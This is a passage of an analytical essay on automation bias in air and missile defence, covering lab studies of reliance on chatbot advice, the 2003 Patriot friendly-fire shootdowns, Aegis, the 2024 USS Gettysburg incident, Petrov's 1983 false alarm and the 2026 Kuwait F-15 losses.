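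Shaw and Nave also conclude that correct AI answers reduced the effect of time pressure. When the chatbot was right, the time limit lowered accuracy by about nine points among frequent users and about 17 among people who rarely or never used it. But participants chose how much to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Correct advice raised accuracy with or without time pressure, but in data pooled from all three experiments, time pressure lowered accuracy by the same 13.5 points whether people had a correct chatbot or none.

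The participants solved non-military puzzles one at a time, with no other duties, so the countdown only partly simulates information overload. They also had to open a chat window and ask for advice, whereas an air-defence operator sees the software's label without asking. Wharton Executive Education's (2026) summary for managers presents the theory that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. Seven puzzles provide limited evidence for such a broad claim, and even less for claims about weapons crews.

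### Was the reliance unreasonable?

Calling these errors a bias implies that the operators should have relied on the aid less. Critics object that this blames people for decisions that were reasonable given what they knew, such as not checking an aid that has been right 500 times when they have ten other things to do.

Jovchevski and colleagues only partly accept this objection. They distinguish a "weak" form of automation bias, in which people follow the aid without checking easily available evidence, from a "strong" form, in which people know of the contrary evidence and follow the aid anyway. They regard the weak form as plausibly negligent. But they apply the term "automation bias" only where contradictory evidence was available, and they exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload or a lack of time to verify.

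This creates a difficulty for the research described above, because Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency when people had several tasks at once. If that workload was unreasonable, the psychologists would still call the behaviour complacency, but the philosophers would not call it automation bias. Judging whether a workload is reasonable also partly means judging whoever set it. Experimenters can count how often people follow wrong advice, but they cannot determine from that count whether those people deserve blame.

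An aid's advice is worth checking when the probability that it is wrong, multiplied by the probability that a check would reveal the error and by the harm avoided, outweighs the drawbacks of checking. For an air-defence operator, most of those drawbacks come from what happens elsewhere during the check.

Suppose an aid is wrong in one alert in 100, and a check takes ten seconds and reveals eight mistakes in ten. While checking, the operator misses half of any urgent events that arise elsewhere on the screen. For every 1,000 checks, the results would be:

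| Urgent events elsewhere | Wrong alerts caught | Other events missed |
|---|---|---|
| One every two hours | 8 | 0.7 |
| One every ten minutes | 8 | 8 |
| One every two minutes | 8 | 42 |

An operator on a quiet watch would have little excuse for skipping the check. During an attack, routine checking would do more harm than good unless acting on a wrong alert was more than five times as harmful as missing another event. Acting on a wrong alert could well be that harmful if it might lead the crew to fire on an airliner. An operator could therefore reasonably accept most of the software's labels unchecked during an attack, but would still have a duty to check before recommending a launch.

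The answer also depends on what the operator knows about the aid. Its mistakes may cluster. It might be wrong in 1 alert in 100 overall but in 20 in 100 near a busy airport. There, 1,000 checks would catch 160 wrong alerts, and checking would be worthwhile even during an attack if the two kinds of error were equally harmful. A crew that knew only the overall figure might skip the check in good faith. Responsibility would then lie mainly with whoever knew about the pattern, or should have looked for it, and did not tell the crew.

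If operators look without taking in what they see, a check might reveal only one mistake in ten, instead of eight. It would take just as long but catch only one wrong alert in every 1,000. An order to check everything could then use up the crew's time, prevent hardly any errors, and make it easier to blame the operator afterwards.

By this test, Skitka's students had little excuse for not checking their instruments, which took little more than a glance at another part of the screen. The students in the life-support experiment were explicitly told to check. But mistakes had little or no consequence for the participants in either experiment, so they had less reason to check than a missile crew would. When Shaw and Nave paid people 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery and told them at once whether they were right, the share of wrong chatbot answers they rejected rose from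 20 to 42 per cent. Laboratory error rates may therefore exaggerate how often people defer when the stakes are high, although even with these incentives and feedback people accepted most of the wrong answers.

Designers share the responsibility. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares how Airbus and Boeing design their cockpits and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. Jovchevski and colleagues cite the Patriot crews that fired on friendly aircraft in 2003 as an example of the harm automation bias causes, but by their definition this was automation bias only if the crews had the time and evidence to recognise the mistake.

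## Missile defence: the Patriot system in 2003 and since

In the first two weeks of the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. During the campaign they also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. None of those missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. The same software and crews with the same training produced both results, so Patriot's record makes it hard to say simply that automation helps or harms.

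### Why ballistic missiles need automation

A missile falling at 1.5 kilometres per second covers 90 kilometres in a minute. In that time, the defenders have to detect it, work out where it will land, decide whether to defend that place, choose a launcher and fire early enough for the interceptor to meet it. An unaided person could not do the calculations that quickly for one missile, let alone several. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he writes that engaging a ballistic missile is too complex and too quick for a person to take part in every step.

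The unaided operator is therefore a different baseline here than in the experiments. A crew without identification software can still judge an aircraft by its height, speed and behaviour, and will often be right. But an unaided crew would miss practically all ballistic missiles, so almost every interception of one is a benefit of automation. The dispute is about how many false alarms come with automation and which decisions a person should keep.

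The software also prevents some unnecessary launches. A US Central Command spokesperson said batteries held their fire against six other Iraqi missiles because of where they were predicted to land, as reported in Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

The case for automation is even stronger when many missiles arrive together. Hawley is one of the sharpest critics of how the Army used Patriot, but he accepts that a large salvo could overwhelm operators who had to approve each launch. He adds that a crew could also let missiles through in such an attack if it trusted the software too little and kept interfering with it.

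Patriot's engineers took its automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard would have fired only in a nuclear war, when the tolerance for mistakes would have been very high. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there is more air traffic and more ambiguity. The Army fielded it in 1984, mainly to defend against aircraft, and advised crews to leave the automatic mode off. CSET reports that crews switched it on against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and that by 2002 Army guidance had made it the default.

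### From detection to launch

A Patriot battery's radar detects and tracks an object. Software compares the track's speed, height and flight path with stored criteria for each type of threat, checks whether the object answers identification friend or foe (IFF) signals, and puts a symbol on the operators' screens. The operators, who sit in a van called the engagement control station, are supposed to add what they know from other sources, such as battalion headquarters, and then apply the rules of engagement.

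| Step | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting and tracking | Computer | Computer |
| Classifying the track | Computer, unless the crew chooses to do it by hand | Computer |
| Ranking the threats | Computer | Computer |
| Deciding to fire | An operator must approve | The system fires unless an operator stops it |
| After launch | An operator can abort the missile in flight | An operator can abort the missile in flight |

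The same wrong symbol can appear on the screen in both the automatic mode and the mode that requires an operator's approval, so requiring approval helps only when the operator has some reason to doubt the symbol. Hawley criticises the automatic mode for being close to all or nothing, with few points at which a crew can influence what the computer does next.

### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado, the second of a pair returning from Iraq, was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight towards them. They queried the track by IFF, got no reply and fired in self-defence, killing the Tornado's two crew members.

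The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, whose investigators had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries. The software had applied its criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles as written. These were based on the many such missiles available worldwide, and were so broad that a Tornado beginning a normal descent met them. The investigators thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the threat known to exist in Iraq.

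The missing IFF reply had a separate cause. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an encrypted IFF mode, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. The ground crew had checked the Tornado's Mode 4 before the engines started, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the flight. The most likely explanation was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery could not try Mode 1 because nobody had loaded the codes. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although a power failure that disabled the whole transponder would also have stopped Mode 1 from working.

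The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, the other Tornado's IFF was working. A crew that knew two aircraft were returning together might have guessed that the track giving no IFF response was the second Tornado.

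Accounts differ widely on how long the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, mentions less than ten seconds. The Cove gives three minutes from classification to the aircraft's destruction, which includes the interceptor's flight and is compatible with a minute for the decision. The Ministry's figure seems the most reliable because it comes from an inquiry into this event, while Hawley gives his in passing as an example of how short Patriot's timelines are.

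The crew might have been able to call the neighbouring battery in a minute, but not in ten seconds. The inquiry also concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting was therefore the best check they had, but they could not have known that, and if the symbol had been correct, waiting could have got them killed.

The American and British authorities emphasised different causes. US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British defence minister Ivor Caplin told Parliament that no single cause was to blame and listed the transponder among several factors (Caplin, 2004). The British account fits the evidence better, since a silent transponder alone would not have made the Tornado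 look like a missile.

### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Two days later, according to *Machine Failing*, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired at it. Nobody was hurt, and accounts differ on whether he destroyed the battery or only hit a radar. The Patriot had launched nothing, so the final error was the pilot's, but the radar lock prompted it. Such locks happened often enough that pilots feared flying in airspace that Patriots covered. False alarms can evidently cause harm even when the crew doesn't fire, because they make others on the same side afraid of the system.

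The third incident followed an attempt to make Patriot safer. After the loss of the Tornado, units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley says commanders apparently wanted a second look before each engagement.

On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference, and *Machine Failing* explains that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could create "ghost tracks". The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker near the supposed target, found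 no missile, and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The tactical director's error was different in kind from the one in Kuwait. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado accepted a wrong classification and chose to fire, which is an ordinary commission error. The tactical director had not yet decided to fire. Either he did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode, or he forgot what that meant once the launchers were ready. Under the standby rule, his order to ready the launchers sounded like a precaution but was in effect an order to shoot.

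The official findings were harsher on the soldiers than Hawley is. Central Command found that two batteries had misidentified the jet and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it believed he had enough evidence after the launch to abort the missile. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and says that the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do. He gives no figure for how long the director had to abort. It is hard to judge between him and the board without knowing that or which procedures the soldiers violated.

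Hawley's description of the case also changed. In 2007 he wrote that the system misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, but in 2017 he wrote that it generated a false missile track and the interceptor then homed in on the aircraft. If the later version is right, the crew may never have seen a separate track for the F/A-18 to compare with the false one.

After the second shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. In signal detection terms, this sharply raised the criterion for firing. The change protected friendly aircraft, but asking for permission often takes longer than the time available to intercept a ballistic missile. No more missiles came, so it is not known how many would have got through.

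### What the 18 per cent figure measures

Hawley's 2007 report counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Two out of 11 is 18 per cent, a figure that helped persuade the commander of the Army's air-defence centre to ask for Hawley's investigation. It is sometimes easy to read as the chance that Patriot would misidentify an aircraft, but it is the share of engagements that hit the wrong target. The same two shootdowns look very different with other denominators:

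| Two shootdowns divided by | Result |
|---|---|
| 11 engagements | 18% |
| About 41,000 coalition sorties | 1 in 20,500 |
| Two million observations of friendly aircraft | 1 in a million |

The last row is based on a remark by the Defense Science Board. About 60 batteries were deployed, and many of them could observe the same flight, so the Board put the number of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft in the millions. The table uses two million, a low reading of "millions."

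The share of engagements that hit friendly aircraft depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. With the same two shootdowns, it would have been about 2 per cent if Iraq had fired 90 missiles at defended areas, and 100 per cent if it had fired none. The software and crews could have been equally reliable in all these cases, as the earlier calculation with rare targets suggests. The sample is also very small. If the eleven engagements are treated as a random sample, they are compatible with a long-run share anywhere from 2 to 52 per cent.

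The rate per sortie has the opposite weakness. Many of the 41,000 flights probably never approached a battery in a way that could resemble a missile, so the average greatly understates the risk to an aircraft with a dead transponder descending towards a Patriot. Neither figure includes the F-16. *Machine Failing* includes it and counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25 per cent, but this treats the F-16's attack on a Patriot as an engagement by a Patriot.

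The 18 per cent still matters to a commander deciding whether to let crews fire, because it means that nearly one in five American Patriot engagements in that campaign was against a friendly target. But it is a poor measure of how well the system told aircraft from missiles.

### Too much trust or too little information

Hawley traces the shootdowns to a long chain of decisions. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but developers did not fully fix the problem and the Army did not teach operators about it. Apparent success against Scuds in 1991 encouraged a culture of firing early and trusting the system without question. Training consisted largely of drills, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. The Army's own board concluded that Patriot was too deadly a weapon for crews with so little training.

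On this account, the operators showed automation bias, but Hawley warns against blaming them too much. The general who requested his investigation described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that people can stay alert for that long and then take over competently, however well they mean.

Other explanations put more weight on the information available to the crews. The Defense Science Board first pointed to IFF, whose encrypted mode had performed very poorly in the war and in many earlier exercises. It also found that Patriot, Aegis and the AWACS radar aircraft did not share and match their tracks in the way commanders tended to assume, so a battery could be "very much alone". The Board also criticised the largely automatic way of operating as a poor match for this war, but thought the same design would be needed against heavy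 missile attacks.

The two shootdowns do not support these explanations equally. The table shows what would probably have happened in each case if one factor had been different. The Tornado column follows the British inquiry except in its last row, and the F/A-18 column is mostly inferred from Hawley's account.

| Change | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Working transponder on the aircraft | No launch | Probably no effect on a false track |
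| Tighter criteria for anti-radiation missiles | Probably no launch | No effect |
| Full communications | Crew more likely to recognise a friend | Unclear, since the command post itself gave the order |
| Crew more inclined to wait or doubt | Software would probably have reclassified the track | Director might have held back or aborted the missile |
| Semi-automatic mode | Little effect if the crew approved the launch anyway | No accidental launch, though the crew might have approved one |

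Only a more sceptical crew might have prevented both, which supports Hawley's argument. But crews need a reason to doubt what the system shows them. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a hostile symbol, a track heading towards them and no IFF reply, and an operator can hardly allow for a fault that nobody has mentioned. They might have doubted the symbol if their training had covered the known misclassifications, or what weapons Iraq was likely to have. This suggests that the thin training did harm mainly because it didn't teach crews when the software failed. Simply telling them to trust it less would not have helped them identify the wrong symbol.

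Hawley's evidence is also limited, because his team could not compare the Patriot crews it watched with others who had learned to question the system. The team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people with knowledge of the events and observed crews training and operating. Hawley had warned the Army about automation in 1992, and one of the Army's investigators later told him that his paper had predicted everything that went wrong. The earlier warning makes his explanation more credible than one devised afterwards, although a general warning about over-reliance would fit many different accidents.

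The Tornado shootdown probably resulted more from bad information than from misplaced trust in the automation. The F/A-18 shootdown is closer to Hawley's diagnosis, because the people involved misunderstood the automation they were supervising. But even in that case, the software reported a missile that did not exist, and a better-designed system would have made it clear to the director that readying a launcher would fire it.

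### The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis

CSET compares Patriot with Aegis because the two systems have similar capabilities, including firing without human input, but the Army and the Navy use them differently. The Army relied on the automatic mode and trained crews to act on its results, while the Navy preferred people to decide. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. Two people in a Patriot van had far less opportunity to correct each other. The Army later tested a larger Patriot command post that resembled the one on an Aegis ship.

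Aegis also seems to offer finer control than Patriot. Its crews can activate separate rules for querying IFF, assigning identities, alerting operators to threats and firing automatically. That comes closer to what Hawley found missing in Patriot, a way to automate only part of an engagement.

The comparison is less clear on how crews were told to handle doubt. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF equipment might be faulty and told crews to have other units look at an unidentified contact. But if time was short and no correct reply came, they were to assume the contact was an enemy. A ship's crew applying this rule to the Tornado would have reached the same conclusion as the Patriot crew.

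Putting people in charge does not prevent such errors, as was clear in 1988 when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Flight 655. The ship's Aegis system left the crew to judge whether the aircraft was civilian, so they were not ignoring a correct answer from an aid. CSET writes instead that Aegis identified it as civilian and that the crew failed to recognise this.

CSET concludes that both approaches carry risks, and the evidence supports little more than that. One shootdown by an Aegis ship and two by Patriot batteries cannot show which policy causes fewer errors, because nobody has published how many tracks each kind of crew judged in comparable conditions. The Aegis and Patriot crews also differed in staffing, communications and the threats they faced. CSET notes that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong identification,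 so requiring human approval did not prevent the error.

### Raids since 2024 and the trouble with interception rates

In 2005, the Defense Science Board expected future wars to be harder for Patriot, because crews would have to deal with missiles and aircraft at the same time. Kuwait faced both at once in March 2026. During attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, its air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members ejected and survived.

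The first reports disagreed about what had shot down the US F-15s. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited people familiar with the matter who suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* acknowledged a similar report but said the general consensus pointed to a Kuwaiti Patriot. The accounts in the first article are stronger evidence because they are specific and come from people with some knowledge of the event. If they are right, the incident centred on a pilot's decision and should not be added to Patriot's record, though a ground system could still have contributed by passing on a wrong identification.

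A Patriot was also suspected in Ukraine, which in August 2024 was investigating whether one had shot down an F-16, according to a headline carried by DefenseMirror's *Kuwaiti Air Defense Shoots Down Three U.S. F-15E Jets in "Friendly Fire"* (2026). A suspicion is weak evidence about the software or the crew, but both cases suggest that protecting friendly aircraft during missile and drone attacks is still difficult more than 20 years after the Tornado was shot down.

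A mass raid both strengthens and weakens the case for trusting automation. When hundreds of missiles and few friendly aircraft are in the air, far more of the alerts will be genuine, so it makes sense to follow them quickly. But the software's error rate may also rise. Ghost tracks came from radars operating close together, which is likely when a country concentrates its defences. Drones and cruise missiles also fly more like aircraft than ballistic missiles do, so they are harder to distinguish from friendly aircraft. Missiles were rare in 2003, so that experience is little help in judging which effect is larger.

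Armed forces usually describe the results of such raids by the share of missiles intercepted. That share depends first on which missiles are counted. In 2003, Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened defended areas, or nine of 15 if the total includes the six that batteries deliberately let fall. The batteries were right to leave those six alone, but including them in the total counts them as failures.

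It can also be hard to establish whether an interception took place. The Defense Science Board was confident about eight of the nine engagements, because enough other sensors had observed them, and called the ninth a probable success. Claims about the 1991 Gulf War were far more disputed. Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues (1999), in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*, reviewed a long public dispute over the Army's studies of Patriot's performance and an analysis by two scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

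Even an accurate interception rate reflects both human judgement and the performance of the interceptors. Suppose that a crew and its software identify every missile correctly, and each interceptor has a 60 per cent chance of hitting. Firing one interceptor at each missile would stop 60 per cent of them. If the chances are independent, firing two would stop 84 per cent without any improvement in human judgement.

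Software can cause a miss without any operator error. In 1991, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud that hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. Army investigators blamed a timing error that made tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Crews had no practical way to see this error, so a crew that trusted its screen could miss a missile. *Machine Failing* reports that specialists knew of the fault and had written a correction but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

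An interception rate also leaves out false alarms. A battery that fired at everything would have a very high rate but would kill many friendly pilots. Patriot's rate in 2003 was perfect or nearly so, and it would have been the same however many friendly aircraft the batteries had shot down.

To find out whether automation reduced human error in a raid, analysts would need to know how the software classified each track, how the crew responded and what the object was. They would also need a comparison. Unaided crews are not a useful one for ballistic missiles, but analysts could compare crews in automatic and semi-automatic mode during the same simulated raid, which would include friendly aircraft, some with their transponders switched off. The number of missiles stopped and aircraft spared in each mode would show the benefit of requiring the operator's approval, and how many missiles get through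 while the operator decides.

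## When the inputs are missing, degraded or ambiguous

When a friendly aircraft's transponder fails, a decision aid loses its most important input but still has to display something. The software typically compares its readings with a threshold and draws one symbol for objects above it and another for those below, so an object that barely passes gets the same symbol as one that passes easily. An operator who sees only the symbol can't tell whether the evidence behind it was strong, weak or absent.

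Missing, wrong and ambiguous data each call for a different check. When a friendly aircraft's identification reply never arrives or the software fails to display it, the crew needs to know whether the equipment works. Comparing data with another source may reveal errors, such as the military code that the Vincennes crew attached to an airliner. Ambiguous data are accurate but fit two explanations. The Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003 was descending towards the battery, as a missile would. Measuring its descent more precisely would not have helped, but waiting or using a different kind of evidence might have.

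Missing data are especially misleading when the operator doesn't know they are missing. Suppose ten of every 100 tracks approaching a ship are hostile. Hostile aircraft never send a friendly IFF reply, and a working system displays replies from 98 per cent of friendly aircraft. About 12 tracks will then show no reply, and ten of them, or 85 per cent, will be hostile. If a fault hides half of the friendly replies, about 56 tracks will show no reply and only 18 per cent of those will be hostile. An operator who hasn't heard about the fault will still treat a missing reply as strong evidence that a track is hostile.

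A crew could discover such a fault by querying aircraft it knows to be friendly. If the fault hides half of the replies at random, the chance that five friendly aircraft would all show up correctly is about 3 per cent. But an intermittent fault may be absent during the test, and the result is useful only if the crew passes it on to the next watch.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Gettysburg, an Aegis ship, was in charge of air defence for the carrier's strike group. The Navy released a redacted, 152-page investigation in December 2025.

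The carrier had launched strikes on the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, at around 5 p.m. Link 16 failed from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m., according to Military Times. The Houthis responded sooner than expected with drones and anti-ship missiles, and commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. Gettysburg's captain, whose ship had taken no part in planning the mission, was surprised by the change and called his superiors to voice concern.

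As the jets returned, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and observers on Gettysburg came to believe that all friendly aircraft had landed. The ship was also recovering its own helicopter, so it reduced its radar coverage until shortly before it fired. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that a radar aircraft overhead was having radar problems too. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch in the combat information centre changed while the jets were returning, and that the new operators did not know about a fault in the IFF system. The jets appeared on their screens as "unknown".

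Gettysburg fired both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. GMT. Its crew had mistaken the first jet for a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. The first jet's two crew members ejected just before the missile hit and were later rescued. The second jet's crew turned on their afterburners and watched the other missile pass one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The ship also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

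The Link 16 outage had ended more than two hours earlier, so it can't by itself explain why the jets appeared as unknown. But investigators found that the link had been performing noticeably worse for weeks, and they listed a problem with the messages aircraft send to report their own position and identity.

The belief that everyone had landed was probably at least as important as the missing replies. In the earlier example, 90 of every 100 tracks were friendly, but a crew that thinks no friends are left in the air will treat every unknown track as hostile, even if it knows IFF is unreliable. A friendly reply from a working IFF system could have corrected that belief. The jets' behaviour probably didn't correct it, because an aircraft coming in to land flies towards the carrier, as an anti-ship missile might.

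### What the investigators found

The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion across the strike group, but mentions no equipment fault. Press accounts show that the investigation itself gave equipment a much larger role.

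Several watchstanders told investigators that IFF failed often. Sometimes the display showed stale replies or did not show replies in Mode 5, the encrypted military mode. At other times the system failed to match replies with tracks from the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), a network that combines radar data from several ships and aircraft. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and affected other ships. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, according to TWZ.

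Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that investigators also criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This criticism is only partly fair to the operators on duty. They did not know that IFF was not working, and nobody had properly reported the faults up the chain of command. But the failures were frequent enough for the ship's crew to know that a missing reply meant little. Investigators also found "multiple data points" that should have identified the jets as friendly. If those were available to the operators, the error fits the usual definition of automation bias, although the crew over-trusted the absence of a friendly reply.

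The training findings mostly concern how little Gettysburg had worked with the rest of the strike group. They had operated together on only seven of the previous 45 days. One strike group official said that their joint exercise before deployment had lasted just two days, too short to find out what didn't work and try something else. More practice together might have taught the cruiser's crew how the carrier's jets returned to the ship, but it would not have fixed the IFF software.

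Investigators concluded that the captain had low situational awareness, that his team could not help him regain it, and that firing was wrong given all the information available to him. That standard is demanding, because information available on a ship does not always reach the person deciding. The investigators also found failures above him in the chain of command. The air-defence briefing for the mission lacked full approval and did not go to every unit involved. After the first report of the engagement, the strike group's battle watch captain took almost five minutes to give the order to hold fire. A quicker order could hardly have saved the first jet, since both missiles were in the air within about a minute, but it would have protected any others still returning.

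The Navy blacked out many of the conclusions, so it is hard to know how much weight investigators gave each cause. On the published evidence, working IFF would probably have prevented the shootdown, and a correct count of the aircraft still in the air might have too. Better joint training would have made a correct count more likely.

### Three checks that depend on one program

Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more detailed account of the equipment months before the Navy released its investigation. He relied on unnamed sources, so his account should be treated more cautiously than the official findings. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, he writes that the ship's orders under attack were to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly". He adds that the missile system blocks a launch at any target that has returned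 a positive Mode 5 reply. If both points are right, a lost reply removed the last automatic safeguard and also met the condition for firing.

According to Eyer, at least one operator received a friendly reply from the jet. The ship then reduced its radar coverage for the helicopter. When the radar found the jet again, someone identified it as an incoming missile. This suggests that when an aid loses a track, it can also lose the correct identity attached to it, and the operator must then identify the aircraft again with less information than before.

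Eyer also describes a fault in Aegis's identification software, which persistently held up three kinds of message: IFF replies, the position reports that aircraft send over Link 16, and reports from operators who recognise an aircraft by its radar emissions. One operator recognised the jet this way and reported it by pressing a button, but the report never got through. The Navy has confirmed an IFF software problem, but the public accounts do not confirm the rest. Eyer also mentions a report that the jet was not transmitting on Link 16, in which case the software had no position report to hold up.

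A shared fault of this kind would make silence from all three sources much less informative than it looks. Suppose each source fails to identify a friend 5 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all three will miss the same friend only once in 8,000 cases. If a software fault also blocks all three 1 per cent of the time, they will miss the same friend about once in 100 cases. A crew that treated the three silences as independent evidence would overestimate their combined strength by a factor of about 80.

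### Whether the Aegis crews were better protected

After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, some observers thought the Navy's approach was safer because it used larger teams and relied more on human decisions. Gettysburg shot down a friendly F/A-18F despite having both advantages. It also had far better sensors and networks than Vincennes did in 1988, as TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* points out.

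The case weakens the argument that a larger team will catch an error that two people in a Patriot van would miss. A team helps only if the person with the right information can get it to the person about to fire. On Eyer's account, two operators on Gettysburg had evidence that the jet was friendly, and someone on the carrier said it was friendly over the air-defence radio circuit, but not forcefully enough to be heard. The official finding about backup also supports this point. Skitka's pairs of students missed as many events as individuals did, and the sailors were likewise not independent checks on one another, because they shared the same displays and probably the same belief that the aircraft had landed.

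Aegis crews may still have been better protected than Patriot crews. More than 30 American surface warships took part in sustained combat in the region, and the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. Two mistaken launches in one night are few by comparison, though nobody has published how many friendly aircraft those ships had to identify. The failures also differed, because the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little information beyond what its own system showed, whereas Gettysburg had more information but failed to bring it together. The Navy's arrangement gives a crew more chances to notice a mistake, but Gettysburg's crew missed several at once.

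### Stanislav Petrov's decision in 1983

The best-known example of an operator correctly rejecting an automated warning occurred on the night of 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre near Moscow when the early-warning satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

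The usual explanation is that the satellite's sensors registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as the flame of a rocket engine. The warning gave no indication that the data were ambiguous. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that his screen showed the word "launch" and that the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest".

Petrov's strongest independent evidence was his knowledge of nuclear strategy. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles at once, because a handful would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. He also knew the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. By his account, operators looking for visible signs of a launch had seen none.

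Ground radars, which did not depend on the satellites, showed no missiles either. At first this was weak evidence against an attack, because the radars could not see beyond the horizon and a real missile would have taken several minutes to come into view. The evidence became much stronger as time passed and nothing appeared. Petrov made his decision before the radars could confirm whether the alarm was real, and later said that he had never been certain.

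Gettysburg's captain, like Petrov, lacked the evidence that would have settled the matter, but waiting might not have supplied it. In Petrov's case, working radars would eventually have detected any real missiles. On Gettysburg, the fault in the IFF system meant that a friendly jet might never be identified as friendly. Petrov also had a few minutes to think, and a missile from the United States would have taken roughly half an hour to arrive. A crew that believes a cruise missile is approaching its carrier has much less time.

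Petrov's decision shows that a person can be right when an automated system is wrong. It is often taken as proof that a person should be able to overrule the machine, but one correct override in one attempt is statistically compatible with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 3 to 100 per cent. The case is even less informative because no real attack took place, so an officer who dismissed every warning without thinking would have got the same result.

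We can't measure how good such officers were at overruling the system without knowing what they did when the warning was real. No such cases exist for nuclear attack, and exercises can only partly replace them. Petrov's stated reasons are better evidence of his judgement than the outcome is, but his main reason would have failed against an enemy who opened with a small strike, for instance to disable Soviet communications before a larger one.

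### Three F-15s over Kuwait

The loss of three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait on 2 March 2026 is much harder to interpret because investigators have not published a cause. CENTCOM attributed the loss that day to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which could mean ground batteries or fighters.

New Lines Magazine soon presented the incident as a warning about AI, arguing that expensive high-tech weapons have blind spots and that AI is about to spread through the defence industry. It gave no evidence that an AI system had identified the aircraft or fired at them.

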